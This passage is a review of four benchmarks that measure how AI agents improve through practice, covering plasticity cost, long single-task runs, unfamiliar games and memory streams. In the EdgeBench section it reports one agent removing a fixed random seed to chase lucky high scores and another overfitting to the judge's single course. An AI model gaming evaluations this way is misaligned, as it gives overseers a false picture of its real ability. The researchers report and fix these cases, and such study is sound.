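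The starting level in chess comes from only 12 games, so its standard deviation could be as high as 14 points. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain gains as large as those in the table. But each model had only one lineage per game, so it is unknown whether a second lineage would improve as much.

In NetHack, a dungeon game, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000 over 40 rounds, while Sol's fell from about 570 to 420. Easier games probably don't explain Opus 5.5's gain. The agents played ten new games each round, so changes in difficulty could affect a model's scores, but all the models played the same ten games in a given round, and none of the other five showed a reliable rise.

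### The cost of a gain

Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the gain in held-out score divided by the cost of learning:

P = (S_T − S₀) / C_T

S₀ is the starting score, S_T is the score after T rounds, and C_T is the cost of all training games and revisions up to then, including rejected revisions. This ratio keeps falling if an agent continues to practice after it stops improving. For their main comparison, the researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to the scores and compute the ratio at the point where the agent has made 90% of its total gain.

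Sol gained an average of 298 points per $1,000 across the board games, compared with 233 for Opus 5, 57 for Fable 5 and 14 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 reached the highest scores, but its points cost much more than Sol's or Opus 5's. These figures depend on what companies charge for their models, so halving a model's price would double its plasticity even if it learned no better. The fitted curve also can't rise and then fall, so it smooths over setbacks such as Opus 5's late error in Go.

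### What the agents wrote down

At first, Sol chose each chess move itself. After the first round, it wrote a chess engine, a program that searches ahead for good moves. In a later held-out game, the engine chose every move and won. Fable 5 also wrote an engine and improved it after specific mistakes.

Some of these gains may not depend on experience. A model told that it will play chess could write an engine without seeing a single game. Measuring what the games contributed would require a control in which the model uses the same amount of computation to revise its library but gets no feedback. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run this control.

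One recorded lesson clearly changed the agent's play, but only in one position. Sol lost a training game after moving its queen too early, a move the stronger engine had marked as a mistake. Sol added the move to a list of moves to avoid in that exact position. When the position came up again in a held-out game, Sol's engine played a different move. With the entry removed, it repeated the mistake.

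Other lessons had no effect or did harm. GPT-5.5 wrote more and more rules against capturing a certain pawn early, but its list of prepared opening moves overrode them, so it kept capturing the pawn. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes lost because it ran out of model calls, so it wrote a note to play the first legal move listed without comparing options. In one game, following this advice made it lose a knight on the third move.

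### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies progress within a single long task instead of across games. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. The agent works on a task for at least 12 hours. At any time, it can run its own tests and submit versions to a separate judge, which scores them on hidden tests or criteria and returns feedback. Each of five models made three 12-hour runs per task. Including some longer runs, the data cover about 38,000 hours.

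Averaged over the tasks, each model's score closely follows a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that level, and β sets how steep the curve is. If S_max is 60, t_mid is one hour and β is 0.5, the score rises more and more slowly, from 30 after one hour to 40 after four and 48 after 16.

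The formula accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average score over time (R² = 0.998). A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted scores for the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point.

However, S(t) is the best score so far, not the score of the agent's current work, so it can't fall. Each model's curve averages about 400 such records, so it would rise smoothly even if many individual runs were erratic. The close fit is therefore weak evidence about why the scores rise.

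### What repeated search alone would produce

A similar curve can arise without learning. Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at three tasks, and its chances of solving them in any given hour are 50%, 5% and 0.5%. The expected share solved is 19% after one hour, 38% after four and 51% after 12. The easy task produces most of the early rise, and the harder ones keep the curve rising slowly afterwards.

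Zhu and colleagues also fitted a Weibull curve, a family that includes the curve for repeated attempts at a single task. Its typical error was 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. They acknowledge that the difference is too small to show which curve is better, and prefer the log-sigmoid for theoretical reasons. In their theory, each solved part of a task can help the agent solve the remaining parts. If x is the share already solved, progress is proportional to x(1 − x), because the agent needs both solved parts to build on and unsolved parts to work on.

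A better test is to restart the agent without its history. The researchers did this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, comparing a continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best restarted attempts averaged 36.1.

The seven-point gap is evidence that the agent benefited from its earlier work, but the restarted agent still reached 84% of the continuous score. The gap also has causes other than learning from feedback, because a restarted agent has to set up the task six times and can't finish a program that takes three hours to write. A closer control would keep the agent's files but delete the feedback and the agent's notes about it. The researchers give no interval for the gap, and the test covers only one model and about an eighth of the tasks.

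### What a smooth average hides

Scores on individual *EdgeBench* tasks often stay level for hours and then jump. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave from detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, when the agent found a better estimate of the masses of the objects that produced the signal. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the whole run, but the agent was still weak at some parts of the analysis.

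A best-so-far score can also reward luck. While developing a NetHack task, the researchers noticed that an agent had removed a fixed random seed from its program because more variable results gave it a better chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. In a walking simulation, another agent scored 301.5 on the one course the judge used but averaged about 12 on 100 others. The researchers revised or dropped tasks with such problems, and the walking task now uses several hidden courses.

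They also report that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. For this comparison, they chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, then measured the gain over the next two hours. Matching the starting scores is a good way to reduce the effect of prior knowledge. But a model that is better at programming will also gain more from its second and third versions, so the trend combines learning with general ability.

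### Games with unfamiliar rules

A model may already know a lot about chess or programming, so it can improve by remembering something instead of discovering it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Learn2Play Bench* with 20 new text games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar or defy common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not.

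Agents play each game five or ten times in a row, in three independent trials. The games score each play automatically, on a scale where 100 is the best known or estimated result. The learning gain is the average score in the last two or three plays minus the average in the first two or three. The table compares five kinds of memory with a control agent that forgets everything between plays. EvoTest rewrites the agent's prompt and part of its code after each play.

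| Memory between plays | Kimi K3: best | Kimi K3: mean | Kimi K3: gain | Opus 5: best | Opus 5: mean | Opus 5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full records | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | +14.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | +8.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| AWM | 56.1 | 37.0 | +4.8 | 50.7 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
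| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | +1.8 | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 |

Without memory, neither model improved, but their best scores were 17 to 23 points above their means, so a chart of the best score so far would have made them appear to improve. Several kinds of memory produced gains that were large compared with the variation between trials, which is good evidence that the agents learned something about the games.

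The gain measure can miss early learning, though. With Kimi K3, EvoTest gained only 1.8 points, but its mean was 16 points higher than without memory. It may have learned most of what it could after one play, or its way of playing may have been better from the start. Comparing first-play scores would help distinguish these explanations.

Full records did best with Kimi K3, but with Opus 5 three other methods gained about as much. Li and colleagues suggest that summaries can turn a hasty conclusion into a rule. In a game about combining gems, EvoTest tried one combination of higher-level gems and it failed. Its next prompt ruled out all such combinations, including ones EvoTest had never tried.

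In half the games, the characters, menus or layouts change between plays while the rules stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose by 4.90 points per play when it replayed an identical version of these games, but by only 2.23 when the details changed. Opus 5's score rose by 4.10 and 3.51 respectively, so more of what it learned seems to have carried over to the changed versions. In the office game, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicated what that boss liked, and scored 137. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

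The researchers also conclude that top human players outscore agents. The best player of each game averaged 84.3, and the best agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code, averaged 81.8. But they picked each game's best player by score from 21 to 30 students, while the agent's figure is an average over three trials. Across all participants, the average best score was 43.6, which is lower than the agents' scores without memory.

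### Streams of familiar tasks

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turns existing datasets into streams of tasks, and the agent can update its memory after each task. The feedback is whether the agent succeeded. The paper compares published memory systems with two that it introduces. ExpRAG retrieves records of similar past tasks, while ReMem also lets the agent prune and reorganize its memory as it works.

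On four sets of multi-step tasks, including ALFWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate was 24% in the basic condition and 78% with ReMem. Most of that difference doesn't come from memory of earlier tasks, because ReAct, which writes out its reasoning between actions but stores no procedures for later, already solved 57%. The fairer estimate of ReMem's advantage is therefore about 21 points. On single-step tasks such as answering questions, the average rose only from 54% to 58%.

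Memory helped more on datasets whose tasks were similar to each other. The correlation between task similarity and ReMem's gain was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only about ten datasets.

When the memory included failed attempts as well as successes, Gemini's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 25% with ExpRAG and from 66% to 57% with ReMem. A plausible reason for the larger drop with ExpRAG is that it passes on bad examples unchanged, whereas ReMem can remove them.

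Task order also affected scores. On ALFWorld and a set of science tasks, ExpRAG averaged 69% when hard tasks came first and 57% when easy ones did, whereas starting with easy tasks may have helped on WebArena. Wei and colleagues suggest that solutions to hard tasks are more widely useful. Their main tables include no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so smaller differences, such as ReMem's 81% against 77%, could be chance.

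### Which claims the benchmarks can support

| Benchmark | Evaluator | Fresh tasks | No-memory control | Repeated runs | Cost measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Plasticity* | Game results | New games, some against stronger opponents | Same model before its first revision | One lineage per model and game | Dollars and tokens spent on learning |
| *EdgeBench* | Hidden tests, simulators and grading criteria | No, one task per run | Restarts, for one model on 17 tasks | Three per task and model | Hours |
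| *Learn2Play Bench* | Game scores | New versions in half the games | Yes, for three models | Three per game | Dollars and tokens per play |
| *Evo-Memory* | Answer keys and task success | Yes, each task in the stream | Yes | None in the main tables | Steps per task |

*EdgeBench* can support the claim that an agent's output on one task improved, and the restarts are some evidence that earlier work helped. The other three can support the stronger claim that an artifact helps on new tasks, though mostly on tasks similar to those the agent practiced. *Learn2Play Bench* provides the strongest evidence, since it combines unfamiliar rules, changing details, repeated trials and a control without memory.

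None of the four benchmarks tests whether a system gets better at improving. *Agent Plasticity* measures how efficiently each model improves its library, but not whether that efficiency grows with experience. To test this, researchers could have the same model learn Hex twice, starting each time with an empty Hex library. In one run, the model could also consult its library from 20 rounds of chess, but only while revising its Hex library, not while playing. If its Hex scores rose faster in that run for the same cost, the chess library would have made it better at improving.
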